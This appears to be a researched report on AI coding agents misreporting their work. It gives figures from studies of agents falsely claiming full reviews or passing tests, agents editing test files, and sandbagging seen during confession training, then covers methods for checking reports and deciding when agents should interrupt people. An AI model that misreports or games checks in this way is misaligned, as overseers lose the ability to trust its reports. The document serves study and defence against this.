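Models that mislead users at similar rates can do so in different ways. Grok-4.6 and Claude Fable 5 both misled the user in about three-quarters of their incomplete runs, but Grok mostly failed to mention the unread material, while Fable mostly claimed a full review. Asking "Which files did you not open?" might help when a report leaves this out, but an agent that claims a full review has in effect already answered that question falsely. Agents that had read less than a tenth of the material claimed a full review about as often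 as those that had read nearly all of it.

To see whether the gaps mattered, the researchers had planted between one and four defects in each scenario.

| What the agent read and reported | Planted defects missed |
|---|---|
| Reached every file | 342 of 1,055 (32%) |
| Missed files, did not mention it | 273 of 650 (42%) |
| Missed files, claimed a full review | 720 of 1,237 (58%) |
| Missed files, admitted it | 367 of 478 (77%) |

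Agents that falsely claimed a full review missed defects about 1.8 times as often as those that reached every file. The main reason is that agents reported 83% of the defects whose evidence they had read in full and only 2% of the others. Agents that admitted their review was incomplete missed defects most often, partly because many of these admissions came from the proof review, where the defects were hardest to find. An admission lets the user know that the review is unfinished and order another, but it is not a sign of better work.

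Smyth and colleagues made the scenarios demanding, because simpler sets of files did not reliably produce the behaviour, and refined them mainly against Claude Opus. The 67.9% is therefore not an estimate of how often agents skip files in general. Every model misled the user in more than half of the runs in which it skipped files, and that finding is more likely to hold in other settings.

### False claims in everyday work

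Yang and colleagues compared 435 work reports from randomly chosen real sessions in SWE-chat with the conversation and tool records that came before each report. They found at least one false or unsupported claim in 162 of the reports (37.24%). One author labelled the reports and another verified the labels.

A report fell into that group if it had even one bad claim, and a typical report contained about six claims that the researchers could check. Of the 162 reports in the group, 62 had one bad claim, 43 had two and 57 had three or more. The researchers gave a wrong file count the same weight as a false statement that a fix was live. A user should therefore expect an error in about one report in three, though most of those reports will also contain true claims.

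These reports are separate from the 339 challenged claims mentioned earlier, which the researchers sorted into four categories.

| Category | Share of claims | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Overstated success | 69.3% | An agent raised a search limit from 100 to 20,000 and told the user to search again to see all the findings. The page still asked for 100. |
| Misreported observations | 13.3% | An agent added four to-do files to the existing six and reported that the total had risen to 14. |
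| Faulty technical explanations | 12.4% | An agent explained that a tool prints no closing message in a trial run. The user had a trial run in which it did. |
| Misattributed evidence | 8.3% | An agent reported that a fix was "already on that PR". The pull request had merged more than an hour before the fix existed. |

The shares add up to more than 100% because some claims fit two categories. In many of these cases the agent had done real work, in that the search limit did change and the fix did exist. The claims are harder to catch as a result, because a reader who checks whether the agent edited the right kind of file will find that it did.

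Misattributed evidence may be more common than the table suggests, since users can challenge only what they notice. *Beyond fabrication* (Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues, 2026) checked 256 numerical claims in 18 research papers written by AI agents. About four in five of the numbers without proper support did exist in the agent's files but came from a different experiment, measurement or run. Anyone who searched the files for such a number would find it and might conclude it was correct.

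In the cases that Yang and colleagues traced, correcting an agent's false claim took a median of three further messages from the user and 5.6 minutes of the agent's recorded working time. The averages were higher, at 4.3 messages and 12.7 minutes, because one in ten repairs took more than half an hour. These times exclude whatever the user spent reading and testing between messages. Users expressed dissatisfaction in 40% of their messages during these repairs, compared with 18% in other sessions. These figures cover only the false claims that somebody caught. An uncaught claim may take much more work to correct later, when other work depends on it.

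The challenged claims came from a larger study, *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), which collected 20,574 sessions, including most of SWE-chat, and used a language model to find where developers objected to something the agent had done. Human reviewers judged 93% of a sample of these episodes to be genuine problems. Of the 16,118 episodes, 22.58% involved an agent misreporting its own work, making this the third most common complaint after breaking an explicit instruction (38%) and misreading what the developer wanted (27%). The 22.58% is a share of complaints, so it doesn't measure how many sessions or reports contained a false claim.

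Tang and colleagues found that problems per user message fell between February 2025 and April 2026, but misreporting made up a growing share of those that remained. Agents may have improved faster at writing code than at describing it. Another possible explanation is that more people moved from agents inside a code editor, where misreporting accounted for 20% of complaints, to agents run from a command line, where it accounted for 27%. The rise was not statistically significant within either group, so the evidence that agents' reporting has got worse relative to their other problems is weak.

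### When agents admit failure

Agents' admissions of failure have so far proved more reliable than their claims of success. In *AgentSWE*, Wang, Qian and colleagues (2026) had coding agents build or improve other agents for jobs such as translating scientific papers and answering questions from a database. The tasks were hard, and most results were poor. For two of the three kinds of task, the researchers compared each final report with the record of the work, the delivered files and the feedback the agent received while working. They counted a report as unsupported only if this evidence contradicted it, so an agent's honest report of passing its own tests did not count as unsupported if the product later failed.

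In 40 of 61 final reports, the agents claimed the work was complete, and in the other 21 they admitted that it was partly unfinished or had failed. Nine reports conflicted with the records, and all nine were among the 40 that claimed completion. If the conflicts had been distributed at random across the 61 reports, the chance of this would have been less than 2%. The sample is small and the reports came from only five models, so an admission could still turn out to be wrong.

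In four of the nine cases, the agent said that code worked or that it had verified the code, although the final version had never run. In another, an agent called its web research tool complete and validated one round after a grader had given both trial cases 5 out of 100 and found no matching citations. The grader's feedback was already in the agent's session when it made this claim.

The agents that these agents built had the same fault. In 13 of 33 projects to extend an existing product, the finished agent reported outcomes that its own records contradicted. One reported that a change had been applied exactly once when the record showed that it had never been applied. A company that uses one agent to build another may therefore have to check both agents' reports.

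### Why agents misreport

Agents make many false claims by reporting a result they expected but did not check. In one session that Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich examined, the agent reported "All tests pass" after searching the test files without running any tests. In 56 of the 339 claims that Yang and colleagues classified, the agent treated a finished step or a limited check as proof that the whole thing worked. These findings don't explain why an agent would state an expectation as a fact.

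The leading explanation is that training rewards apparent success. Developers train agents partly by grading their attempts and reinforcing whatever scores well. If the grader sees only the final report, or seldom compares it with the log, a convincing false claim can score as well as finished work. Suppose a grader gives 1 point for a task that appears finished, 0.5 for an honest report that half of it is done, and 0 for a false claim that it detects. If it detects one false claim in five, a false claim of success earns 0.8 points on average, more than the honest report of half-finished work, so training favours the false claim even though nobody intended this.

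According to Smyth and colleagues, OpenAI attributed its o3 model's false claims about its own actions to graders that had rewarded attempts that looked successful. The company responded by training on impossible tasks and rewarding the model for admitting failure. But the later GPT-5.6 models still misled the user in 94% of their incomplete runs on OverclaimBench. Either the training did not carry over to long file reviews, which are possible but tedious, or other pressures outweighed its effect.

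The errors also tend to overstate success, which suggests that agents are not simply losing track of their work. All 21 admissions of failure in the study by Wang, Qian and colleagues were correct, whereas agents that had lost track should sometimes report a failure that never happened. One agent that claimed completion did understate a test score. The large share of overstated success among the claims that Yang and colleagues classified is weaker evidence, because users have more reason to challenge false reports of success than false reports of failure.

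Training could also produce overclaims without ever rewarding one. If the practice tasks are so easy that the agent always finishes them, the reward does not distinguish doing the work from reporting it as done. The difference appears only later, on a job long enough that the agent may stop early and still report it as done. Smyth and colleagues consider this possible too, but they trained no models, so their results cannot show which explanation is right or whether training is the cause at all.

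Lost context is a second proposed cause. In a long session, the model may lose access to earlier instructions and results, or fail to use them, and then report on work it cannot fully recall. Tang and colleagues attributed only 4.3% of all the problems they studied to lost context, but that total includes problems unrelated to reporting. They also could not determine the cause of 48% of the misreporting episodes, so the true share could be higher. One agent in the *AgentSWE* study described improvements from a version it had not delivered, which is consistent with confusing two versions. But agents in OverclaimBench still overclaimed even though the files fitted within every model's limits, so running out of space cannot be the whole explanation.

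The third proposed cause is that agents pass on claims from subagents without checking them. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5, which Smyth and colleagues quote, acknowledges that the model "can relay claims from subagents to users without verifying them". In the case of the silent audio program, which Yang and colleagues describe, the agent did this when it reported a subagent's guess as an established cause.

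It is less clear how many false reports begin this way. Smyth and colleagues ran a further 1,200 reviews with six Claude and GPT models, requiring subagents in half of them and forbidding them in the other half. Delegation helped agents cover more of the files, but among the reviews that were still incomplete, the share with misleading reports rose for the Claude models and stayed close to 100% for the GPT models. This comparison may overstate the harm from delegation, because subagents may have completed the easier reviews and left only the harder ones incomplete. The experiment also did not trace individual false claims back to a subagent, but it does show that delegating work does not prevent false reports about it.

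Training has the most support of the three explanations, although most of that support is indirect. Whichever explanation is right, users cannot rely on an agent to notice its own overclaims, because the evidence against them was often already in its session.

### What developers report about newer models

Developers have since replaced most of the models in these studies. They report some improvement in system cards, the documents in which a company describes how it tested a new model. In one Anthropic evaluation, a model summarises a coding session in which tests fail and features are missing. According to Digital Applied (2026), a company blog that reviewed the June 2026 card, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote a dishonest summary 65.2% of the time, compared with 4.6% for Claude Fable 5 and 3.7% for Claude Opus 4.8.

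Yet Fable 5 falsely claimed a full review in 39 of its 100 runs on OverclaimBench. The two evaluations require the model to notice different things. A failed test leaves an error message in the session, but an unopened file leaves no trace, so the agent has to compare its list of files with its own actions to find the gap. A low rate on the first evaluation is therefore encouraging for visible failures but is weak evidence about skipped work.

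The published results for later models are broader. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra received roughly half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol in a simulation of over 54,000 coding tasks. The count covers misbehaviour in general, so false claims of completion may have fallen by a different amount. Anthropic describes Claude Mythos 5.1 as less honest under pressure than its other recent models, because it more often follows operators' instructions to assert things it knows to be false. The agents in OverclaimBench, by contrast, overclaimed without being told to.

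A very low score on a developer's own test also needs careful interpretation. GPT-6 Astra scored 0.0% on a test that tempted it to cheat on hard problems. The news site Transformer reported that Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher who had investigated an earlier incident of that kind, was not encouraged to see specific misbehaviours fall from a high rate to about zero in one generation. A developer can train a model out of the failures it tests for while leaving similar ones in place. OpenAI's experience with o3 is a reason to take that possibility seriously.

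## Checking a report against the record

A reader can check whether an agent's report is accurate by comparing it with records the agent did not write. Five methods let a reader check a report without reading the whole log. Four use evidence from the job itself, and the fifth, a confession, is another account by the model.

| Method | Input | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Fields that software fills in | Tool calls, file comparisons, test results, bills | Lists and figures the agent cannot edit |
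| Claims linked to evidence | The report and the log | Each claim with its log entry, or a mark that it has none |
| A second model as checker | The report and the log | A verdict on each claim, with reasons |
| Records kept during the work | Each result as it arrives | A dated list of results and of checks still to do |
| A separate honest account ("confession") | The agent's own session | A list of instructions and whether the agent followed each one |

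### Fields that software fills in

For each field in the report, a developer chooses a source outside the model. A program reads that source when the work ends and fills in the field. The list of changed files can come from comparing a folder before and after the job, the list of commands from the tool calls, the test results from the test program, and the money spent from the provider's bill.

Such a field is only as complete as its source. Claude Code saves copies of files as it edits them so that users can undo its changes. Anthropic warns that this feature does not track files changed by shell commands and usually misses edits by subagents and other sessions. If a developer used these copies to fill in a "files changed" field, the field could stay empty after an agent deleted a folder with a shell command. Comparing the whole folder before and after would reveal the deletion, but would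 also pick up changes other people made in the meantime. A cost field can have similar gaps, since the bill for the model does not include the cost of a cloud server that the agent started and left running.

Software can fill in the facts that it can count or copy. A statement like "The bug is fixed" is a conclusion drawn from several such facts, so the agent still has to write it and someone has to check it.

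### Claims linked to evidence

The first step is to split the report into separate claims. For example, "I fixed the login bug and all tests pass" contains two. The agent or a program then looks for the log entry that supports each claim, attaches it to the claim, and marks any claim that has none.

Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich point out that a claim about an action, such as "I edited the login page", needs a link to the edit, while a claim about an outcome, such as "the bug is fixed", needs a link to whatever verified the fix. They suggest marking outcome claims when the log contains no action that verifies them.

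Some products already require the agent to link its claims to evidence. OpenAI's *Introducing Codex* (2025) includes the coding agent's instructions, which require it to cite the relevant file lines or terminal output in its final response. A reader can then go straight from "tests pass" to the test output. But the agent chooses the evidence, and it may cite a real line that doesn't prove the claim.

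A separate program can choose the evidence instead. *LEDGER* (Kim, Miao and Liu, 2026) describes one that runs alongside a coding agent and copies its session transcript. Fixed rules turn the transcript into records of messages, tool calls and results. A model then groups the records and links them with labels such as "produces", "checked by" and "supports", so that a reviewer can trace a claim back to the original output. The links can be wrong because they are the model's interpretation. The records are more reliable, but Kim and colleagues acknowledge that their live capture may miss some tool activity, so they also keep the full transcript.

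For numbers, Alfaqeeh and colleagues built a checker that uses no model at all. It works in four steps:

1. Take each number in a research paper written by an agent, along with the words around it.
2. Find every value in the agent's result files that rounds to the same number.
3. Score how well the label of each value matches the words around the claim.
4. Repeat the scoring with up to ten slightly different numbers as decoys, and certify the claim only if its score is high enough and beats every decoy.

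The score in step 3 is

$$s = \frac{|C \cap E|}{\sqrt{|C \cup E|}\,\sqrt{|C|}}$$

where *C* is the set of words around the claim and *E* is the set of words in the value's label and file path. In one case a paper gave a "half-chain entropy" of 0.8749 bits. A result file contained 0.87487 under the label "half_chain_entropy_bits", which scored 0.38, well above the threshold of 0.12, and the checker certified the claim. Another claim gave a result of 0.1000. That value appeared 24 times in the agent's files, but the best match was a configuration setting with a score of 0.11, so the checker withheld its certificate. Human annotators agreed that the number came from the wrong source.

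A checker that only searched the files for a claim's number would have accepted between 87% and 95% of the claims that annotators could not trace to a proper source. The full checker certified 85 claims, and annotators could trace 78 of them (92%). But it certified only about a third of the traceable claims. In the final test sample, 19 of the 31 claims it left uncertified were traceable. A claim without a link therefore needs a closer look, but a reader shouldn't assume it is false.

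### A second model as checker

A language model can check claims in ordinary prose, which fixed rules handle badly. Yang and colleagues built FaithDetector for this purpose using GPT-6 Astra. It receives an agent's complete report and the record of the work up to that point, but not the user's later complaints. It picks out the checkable claims and compares them with the record, looking for the kinds of error the researchers had found in earlier reports, such as work credited to the wrong file or a limited test presented as proof. For each claim, it returns a verdict, the evidence and a reason.

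For the baseline, the researchers gave the same model the same material and simply asked it to find any unfaithful (false or unsupported) claims. They tested both methods on 2,356 claims from 409 reports.

| | FaithDetector | Baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Recall: share of unfaithful claims it flagged | 86.98% | 59.71% |
| Precision: share of its alarms that were right | 90.93% | 78.75% |
| F1 for unfaithful claims | 88.91% | 67.92% |
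| F1 for faithful claims | 97.21% | 92.93% |
| Macro-F1 | 93.06% | 80.42% |

F1 combines precision and recall:

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

Macro-F1 is the plain average of the scores for faithful and unfaithful claims, so the rarer unfaithful claims count as much as the faithful ones. The published rates imply that about 480 of the 2,356 claims were unfaithful. A checker that accepted every claim would therefore be right about 80% of the time but have a macro-F1 of only about 44%. The same rates imply that FaithDetector missed about 60 unfaithful claims and raised about 40 false alarms.

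One agent reported that it had built a list with "infinite scroll", although users had to press a "Load more" button. The baseline passed this report, but FaithDetector flagged the discrepancy. In another report, FaithDetector flagged a correct claim that an installation command had created a file, because the agent had not checked for the file afterwards.

These scores are only as reliable as the labels from the researchers' own survey of everyday reports. One author assigned the labels and another verified them. A verifier who sees the first person's answer may accept a mistake that an independent labeller would not have made. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that their labels may contain some of the same errors the detector makes. The reports came from public software projects, so the scores may differ for a company's private work.

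Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich had much less success with a model as judge. They first used simple rules to match claims to log entries, for example by file name. They gave the model the claims that the rules could not place, about half of the total, with a list of candidate actions from the session. To test the judge, they coded 99 of these claims by hand without seeing its verdicts.

| | Judge accepted | Judge rejected |
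|---|---|---|
| Human accepted | 29 | 7 |
| Human rejected | 37 | 26 |

The judge accepted 66 claims and the human coder accepted 36. They agreed on 55 claims, and would have agreed on about 45 by chance. Most of the judge's errors favoured the agent, and the researchers drew no conclusions from its verdicts.

Differences in the claims tested explain part of the gap between the two studies. FaithDetector's test included easy claims and excluded any that the records could not settle. The failed judge received only leftover claims, and the human coder had to answer yes or no to every one. In an earlier round, when the coder could also answer "partial", 77% of the answers were "partial", so many of these claims had no clear answer. The choice of measure does not explain the gap, since the failed judge's macro-F1 works out at about 55%.

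FaithDetector also had more information and probably a better model. It could read the whole record, whereas a list of actions may show that a command ran without showing its result. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich used Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from 2025, for other steps in their study and may have used it as the judge too. The baseline in the FaithDetector study, which used a one-sentence request, still did far better than the failed judge. This suggests that the list of known errors was not the main reason for the gap. The studies differ in too many ways to say how much each factor contributed.

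A stronger model does not remove the bias towards acceptance. Alfaqeeh and colleagues gave Claude Opus 5.5 their annotators' guide and the three best-matching entries for each number. It accepted almost every traceable claim, but also 19 of the 53 that were not traceable, compared with 7 for the simpler checker, which used no model. Of the 52 claims held back from tuning that both the model and the simpler checker accepted, 51 were correct. The researchers recommend using the simpler checker to certify the claims it can and the model to sort the rest for human review.

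### Records kept during the work

An agent that writes its report at the end of a long job has to reconstruct what happened. If it or the software records each result as it arrives, the final report can draw on those entries. Each entry should give the result, the evidence, the time, and the version of the work it applies to. Yang and colleagues recommend listing pending checks separately from established results, so that the next person or agent doesn't mistake one for the other.

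A mistake in such a record can spread. The agent that miscounted a project's to-do items as 14 also wrote the wrong total into the project's status file. After the user noticed, the agent had to correct the file through a pull request. An agent can also omit an entry, which is a reason to have other software write as many entries as possible. in-toto, a project for recording how software is built, has a standard format for test results that lists the overall result, the configuration, and which tests passed, gave warnings or failed.

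Records made during the work also allow earlier checks. In the database example, a program that compared the two databases after each table could have found the first shortened records before the agent reached the deletion step. Yang and colleagues propose returning each discrepancy to the agent before it continues, but they have not tested whether the benefit outweighs the delays and false alarms.

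### Training models to confess

If training rewards false claims of success, one remedy is to reward honesty separately, as OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes. After answering, the model receives a message requesting a confession. In it, the model lists the explicit and implicit instructions it should have followed, assesses whether it followed each one, and describes any uncertainties or difficult judgements. A separate grader scores the confession only for honesty, and this score doesn't affect the reward for the answer, so the model isn't penalized for admitting that it cheated.

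*Why We Are Excited About Confessions* (Barak, Wu and colleagues, 2026) explains why this might work even when the model can fool the grader. Suppose a programming task is so hard that an honest attempt has a 10% chance of passing the tests, while a trick has a 50% chance of fooling the grader. Training then favours the trick. A lie in the confession might also succeed half the time, but admitting the trick takes little effort and the grader can easily verify the admission. An honest confession earns more reward on average than a lie if it convinces the grader more than half the time.

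OpenAI tested a model's confessions while training it with a deliberately weak grader. One task was to write a letter whose sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words. The model learned to put "(12)" or "(18)" after sentences of the wrong length, and the grader wrongly accepted them. The confessions became more accurate over the same training, and by the end they disclosed nearly all such failures.

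Across tests designed to provoke misbehaviour, a version of GPT-5 Thinking broke its instructions and failed to confess in 4.4% of cases on average. That is a share of all cases, including those where the model behaved well, so it failed to confess a higher share of its misbehaviour. OpenAI calls the method a proof of concept and had not trained it at large scale.

Most of the missed confessions came from confusion, for example when the model had not recognised its mistake. This is a serious limitation for work reports, because a confession is less likely to reveal a skipped test when the agent wrongly believes it ran the test than when it knowingly skipped it.

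The follow-up by Barak and colleagues had mixed results. Training made the model more likely to say plainly that its misbehaviour had broken an instruction, but results got worse on a test of sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance. In that test, the model often admitted giving wrong answers but not that it did so to avoid a rule against deploying high-scoring models. As evidence for a monitor, confessions did worse than the model's written reasoning in many cases, although some of the tests suited confessions poorly. Confessions also follow a set form, so a model may answer the questions honestly and still not mention a problem that nobody asked about.

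*Split Personality Training* (2026) uses a different design, in which a small add-on to the model produces the honest account. The add-on is switched off during the main task, so training it cannot affect how the model does its work. Confessions can also be false. *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities* (2026) includes a specific, alarming "confession" from a control model that had no hidden behaviour to confess. Its details largely followed the wording of the question. That model had not gone through OpenAI's training, but the example is a good reason to compare confessions with the log too.

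### Working through "all tests pass"

In a hypothetical case, a software project has 300 tests. At 14:10 an agent runs the 50 billing tests. At 14:25 it edits the invoice code, and at 14:30 it reports, "All tests pass."

| Question | What the record shows | What it means for the claim |
|---|---|---|
| Did any tests run? | One test run, which finished normally | There is a result to examine |
| Which tests? | 50 of 300, of which 48 passed and 2 did not run | "All" is false |
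| On which version? | The code before the last edit | The result does not cover the current code |
| When? | 14:10, fifteen minutes before the edit | The tests need to run again |

The checker should first confirm that the agent ran the tests, because some agents don't. One searched the test files but never ran them. Confirming that every test ran requires a list of the tests that should have run, because the output of a partial run may not mention the others. The checker should also look for changes to the tests. *LEGO-RL* (2026), a paper on training coding agents, reports that agents edited test files at rates of 2.4% to 19.4% before the developers added defences.

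GitHub, a service that hosts software projects, enforces part of the third check. According to GitHub's *Troubleshooting required status checks*, results from earlier versions of the code do not count towards the checks a change must pass before it can join the main project. But a green mark does not prove that a test ran. GitHub's *Status checks* says that a skipped job reports "Success", and that anyone with write permission, which may well include a coding agent, can set the state of a check.

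After these checks, the agent could accurately report: "48 of the 50 billing tests passed at 14:10, and 2 did not run. I changed the invoice code at 14:25 and have not rerun them. I have not run the other 250 tests." If the agent then ran all 300 on the current code and they passed, "all tests pass" would be true, but the code could still be wrong in ways no test covers. In one session that Yang and colleagues studied, an agent had to make sure new, rebuilt and recovered database tables all had the same indexes. Two tests passed and the agent reported "All tasks complete", but its code skipped some existing tables that the tests did not cover.

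### What these checks miss

A report can mislead even if every claim in it is true. In the database example, the agent could report that it had copied all 214 tables, that the record counts matched and that the new server was running well. Each claim would pass a check against the record, but the engineer would not learn that the new database was 8% smaller. Alfaqeeh and colleagues cite a case study by Owen (2026) in which research agents ran many nearly identical experiments and submitted the best result for each dataset. The agents mentioned this selection only in passing or not at all. The reported scores came from real runs, but little of the claimed improvement remained after Owen corrected for the selection.

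Checking claims more strictly can lead an agent to leave more out, because it can avoid false claims by making fewer claims. Yang and colleagues warn that rewarding agents only for avoiding false claims encourages this. They suggest testing graders with three reports on the same work: one that overstates it, one that is accurate and one that is too cautious. A good grader should rate the accurate report above the other two. A reader can also ask how many attempts the agent made before the one it reported.

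Comparing a report with the log cannot reveal effects that the log never recorded. The log may contain the command that started a script but not the files the script changed, or the email an agent sent but not the order a supplier shipped because of it. A second model that reads the same log will miss these effects too, and the agent cannot report an effect it never observed. To find them, someone has to check the files and accounts that the work could have affected, and ask the people it could have affected.

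## When an agent should interrupt a person

A check that runs during the work may find a problem hours before the final summary is due. The agent, or the software around it, must then decide whether to interrupt someone at once or leave the problem for later. An interruption takes people away from other work, and every needless one makes them more likely to ignore the next. But waiting can leave them too little time to prevent harm.

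### A rule for interrupting

Microsoft researchers faced the same choice with email in the 1990s. Horvitz, Jacobs and Hovel (1999), in *Attention-Sensitive Alerting*, proposed alerting a user only when the expected benefit of hearing sooner exceeds the expected cost of the interruption. In a simplified form for agents, the rule is to interrupt now if

$$p \times L \times (s_{\text{now}} - s_{\text{later}}) > C$$

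- *p* is the probability that there is a real problem.
- *L* is the loss if there is a problem and nobody acts.
- *s*<sub>now</sub> is the share of that loss a person would avert if interrupted now.
- *s*<sub>later</sub> is the share they would avert if they found out the next time they looked anyway, for example in a digest.
- *C* is the cost of the interruption, in the same units as *L*.

Suppose there is a 10% chance that an agent has sent a supplier the wrong order, which would cost $2,000. A person could avert 90% of the loss if told now, but only 30% if told tomorrow. Interrupting is therefore worth 0.1 × $2,000 × (0.9 − 0.3) = $120. If an interruption costs $15, the agent should interrupt. For a 2% chance of a $100 loss, with the same percentages averted, interrupting is worth only $1.20, so the problem can wait for the digest.

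The gap between the two shares matters as much as the size of the loss. If a person could avert 90% of the loss whether or not the agent interrupts them, the agent has no reason to interrupt, however large the loss. This is why an email was enough in the database example once the agent had paused before the deletion. Interrupting is also pointless if the time budget has already run out, because *s*<sub>now</sub> is then zero. The monitor that OpenAI describes in *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) combines a pause with an alert, and can stop a long-running session until the user has reviewed it and decided whether the work should continue.

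Horvitz and colleagues assumed that losses grow at a steady rate while a message waits, so they calculated an alert's value by multiplying that rate by the time the alert saved. An agent's mistakes often do their damage all at once, and that kind of loss is easier to express as shares. In both versions, an alert's value depends heavily on how often the person checks without being prompted. Someone who checks on an agent every ten minutes needs fewer interruptions than someone who checks twice a day.

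The cost *C* depends on what the person is doing. The Microsoft system estimated this from the user's calendar, the time of day, keyboard and mouse activity, and sound in the office, then averaged the cost over the possibilities. For example, suppose interrupting an engineer costs $23 when they are concentrating and $3 when they are between tasks. If there is a 60% chance that they are concentrating and a 40% chance that they are between tasks, the expected cost is $15. The cost also varies from person to person. *Intelligent Notification Systems* (2017), a survey of the field, describes research in which some phone users did not mind interruptions at work while others found them very disruptive, so one figure for a whole company will be wrong for many of its staff.

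Several small problems can together justify an interruption that none would justify alone. If a message must be worth at least $15 to justify interrupting someone, three items worth $6 each don't qualify separately, but one message about all three is worth up to $18. The total is lower if the items overlap, and a longer message takes more effort to read.

In one test, the Microsoft system's urgency ratings for 200 emails correlated at 0.9 with those of one of the researchers who built it. This shows that software could learn one person's sense of urgency, but not that the alerts helped anyone.

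### Estimating the chance and the loss

Agents tend to underestimate *p* because they are overconfident. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) had three models attempt 100 difficult programming tasks, then asked another agent built on the same model how likely each finished solution was to be correct.

| Model | Average predicted success | Actual success |
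|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Codex | 73% | 35% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 77% | 22% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 61% | 27% |

Errors of this size can reverse the decision. Gemini's estimates imply a 23% chance of failure, but the true figure was 78%. For a $100 loss, with the same shares as before, an interruption is worth $13.80 at 23%, just under its $15 cost, and $46.80 at 78%.

Agents' doubts during the work were no more useful. Confidence fell as the work went on in 97% of Claude's attempts and 71% of GPT's, but it fell by about as much in successful attempts as in failed ones. An agent that called for help whenever its confidence dropped would have interrupted people almost at random. Telling the reviewing agent to look for bugs helped somewhat. It then confidently predicted success for 45% of failed solutions, down from 72%.

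These models are about a year old, and training can improve such estimates. Hathidara (2026), in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, trained a small model to state at each step how likely it was to complete its task. He measured how often a step from a successful attempt received a higher confidence than a step from a failed one. Across simulated household chores, text adventures and online shopping, training raised this figure from about 50%, no better than chance, to between 68% and 85%. However, a formula that used only the step number and the length of the output scored between 79% and 86%, so some of the improvement reflected how long the attempt had lasted. The trained agent could often predict from the first step which tasks it would fail. It was worse at telling a failing attempt from a successful one at the same task, which is what an agent needs to do once the work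 is under way.

The loss *L* is hard to estimate because it depends on facts outside the task. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes agents that mistake a shared resource for a test copy, or someone else's branch of the code for their own. Such an agent would estimate the loss from a deletion as close to zero. In another case, a user told an agent to "cancel my job", and the agent tried to delete the job with the most similar name, even though that job could have belonged to a colleague.

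An organisation can set *L* in advance instead of leaving it to the agent. *CASEL* (2026), a method for deciding which actions an agent may take without review, assigns each tool a fixed severity based on facts that people can audit, such as whether the tool can change data, how sensitive the data is and whether it moves money. It then adjusts this severity for the size of the action, for example the number of records. This removes much of the guesswork, but the severity will still be too low if nobody has recorded that a "test" database contains real customers.

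### Triggers for asking

Many systems use fixed triggers because they lack good estimates. The A2H message format, which Liang and colleagues designed, has three conditions under which an agent should contact a person:

- **Ambiguity:** the agent's confidence in its next action falls below a threshold. In the checkout example, the threshold was 0.8, and the agent fell below it when it could not tell which configuration file was active.
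- **Criticality:** the action has effects that nobody can reverse, such as deleting a database or transferring funds. Someone marks these actions in advance as requiring approval.
- **Exhausted resources:** the agent is going round in circles or has used its maximum number of steps without finishing.

The ambiguity trigger roughly corresponds to a high *p* and the criticality trigger to a high *L*, but the rule multiplies *p* by *L*. An agent that follows the triggers separately will ask about a harmless choice of file name when it is only 70% sure, and about every transfer of funds, even one of $5. The ambiguity trigger also relies on the agent's confidence, which is the weakest estimate available. The criticality trigger is more dependable because people write the list beforehand, although it misses any dangerous action they left out. Software can easily detect exhausted resources, but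 by then the agent may have wasted hours.

A trigger is useful only if it fires before the agent acts. *AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 models on 263 pairs of almost identical tasks. One task in each pair contained a reason to stop or ask, such as conflicting evidence. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, handled both tasks correctly in 59.5% of pairs. Some agents stopped too late. In one kind of failure, the agent cancelled a traveller's flight, discovered that there was no suitable replacement, and only then reported the problem.

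An agent that asked about everything would avoid that failure, but it would be too slow. *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (2026), a test of whether agents notice missing information, treats asking too many questions as just as bad as asking too few, because using an agent that asks fifty questions per task is slower than doing the work by hand.

*Value of Information* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) replaced fixed thresholds with a calculation much like Horvitz's. Its agents asked a question only when the expected gain from the answer exceeded the effort required of the user. In four settings, including flight booking and medical diagnosis, this did at least as well as the best hand-tuned thresholds. But when *Ask Less, Ask Better* (Zhang, Rezaeian and colleagues, 2026) adapted the approach for simulated customer service, agents using it took up slightly more of the user's attention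 than agents free to ask at will, and completed the tasks slightly less well.

Simply limiting the number of questions reduced the demand on users' attention much more. Zhang and colleagues scored each question for how hard it was to read and whether the agent could have found the answer itself. For example, asking a customer to confirm their only order counts as a greater demand than proposing a replacement that only the customer can approve. With a limit of one to three questions, eight models reduced the total demand by 36% to 73% and kept 86% to 94% of their task scores. The users were simulated, and the 6% to 14% drop in task scores could include mistakes that matter more than a few avoided questions, so such limits suit shopping help better than database deletions.

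### Several agents, one person

Someone who runs several agents at once cannot answer them all at once, so each question also delays the others. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (Wang, Liu and Wang, 2026) models this situation mathematically. Each agent lacks one piece of information. In each period, it can search its records for that information or do other parts of the task. It can also send a question and carry on while it waits. In each period, the person is available with probability *a* and answers at most one question. The aim is to minimise the total cost of delays, searches, notifications and answers.

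Consider an agent that has sent its question and has no other work to do. While the person is away, it should keep searching as long as

$$q\left(h + \frac{w}{a}\right) > c$$

where *q* is the chance that the next search succeeds, *h* is the cost of the person's time to answer, *w* is the cost of one period's delay and *c* is the cost of a search. A successful search saves the answer and an average wait of 1/*a* periods. Each failure makes it less likely that the information is in the records at all, so *q* falls. In one example, an answer and a period of delay each cost 1, a search costs 0.1 and the person is available half the time. If there is a 60% chance that the records contain the information, and each search then has a 50% chance of finding it, the agent should give up after five failures.

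An agent should often ask sooner when it has other work to do in the meantime. Suppose a purchasing agent doesn't know the longest delivery time its manager will accept. If it still has to calculate the suppliers' costs, it can send the question and do the calculations while it waits. If it has finished everything else, it may do better to look for the answer in earlier orders before asking.

Letting agents withdraw a question when they find the answer themselves also encourages them to ask early. In one calculation, this raised the person's chance of having to answer from 50% to 75% but lowered the total cost from 3.60 to 3.55. So the number of questions is a poor measure of how well agents use someone's attention.

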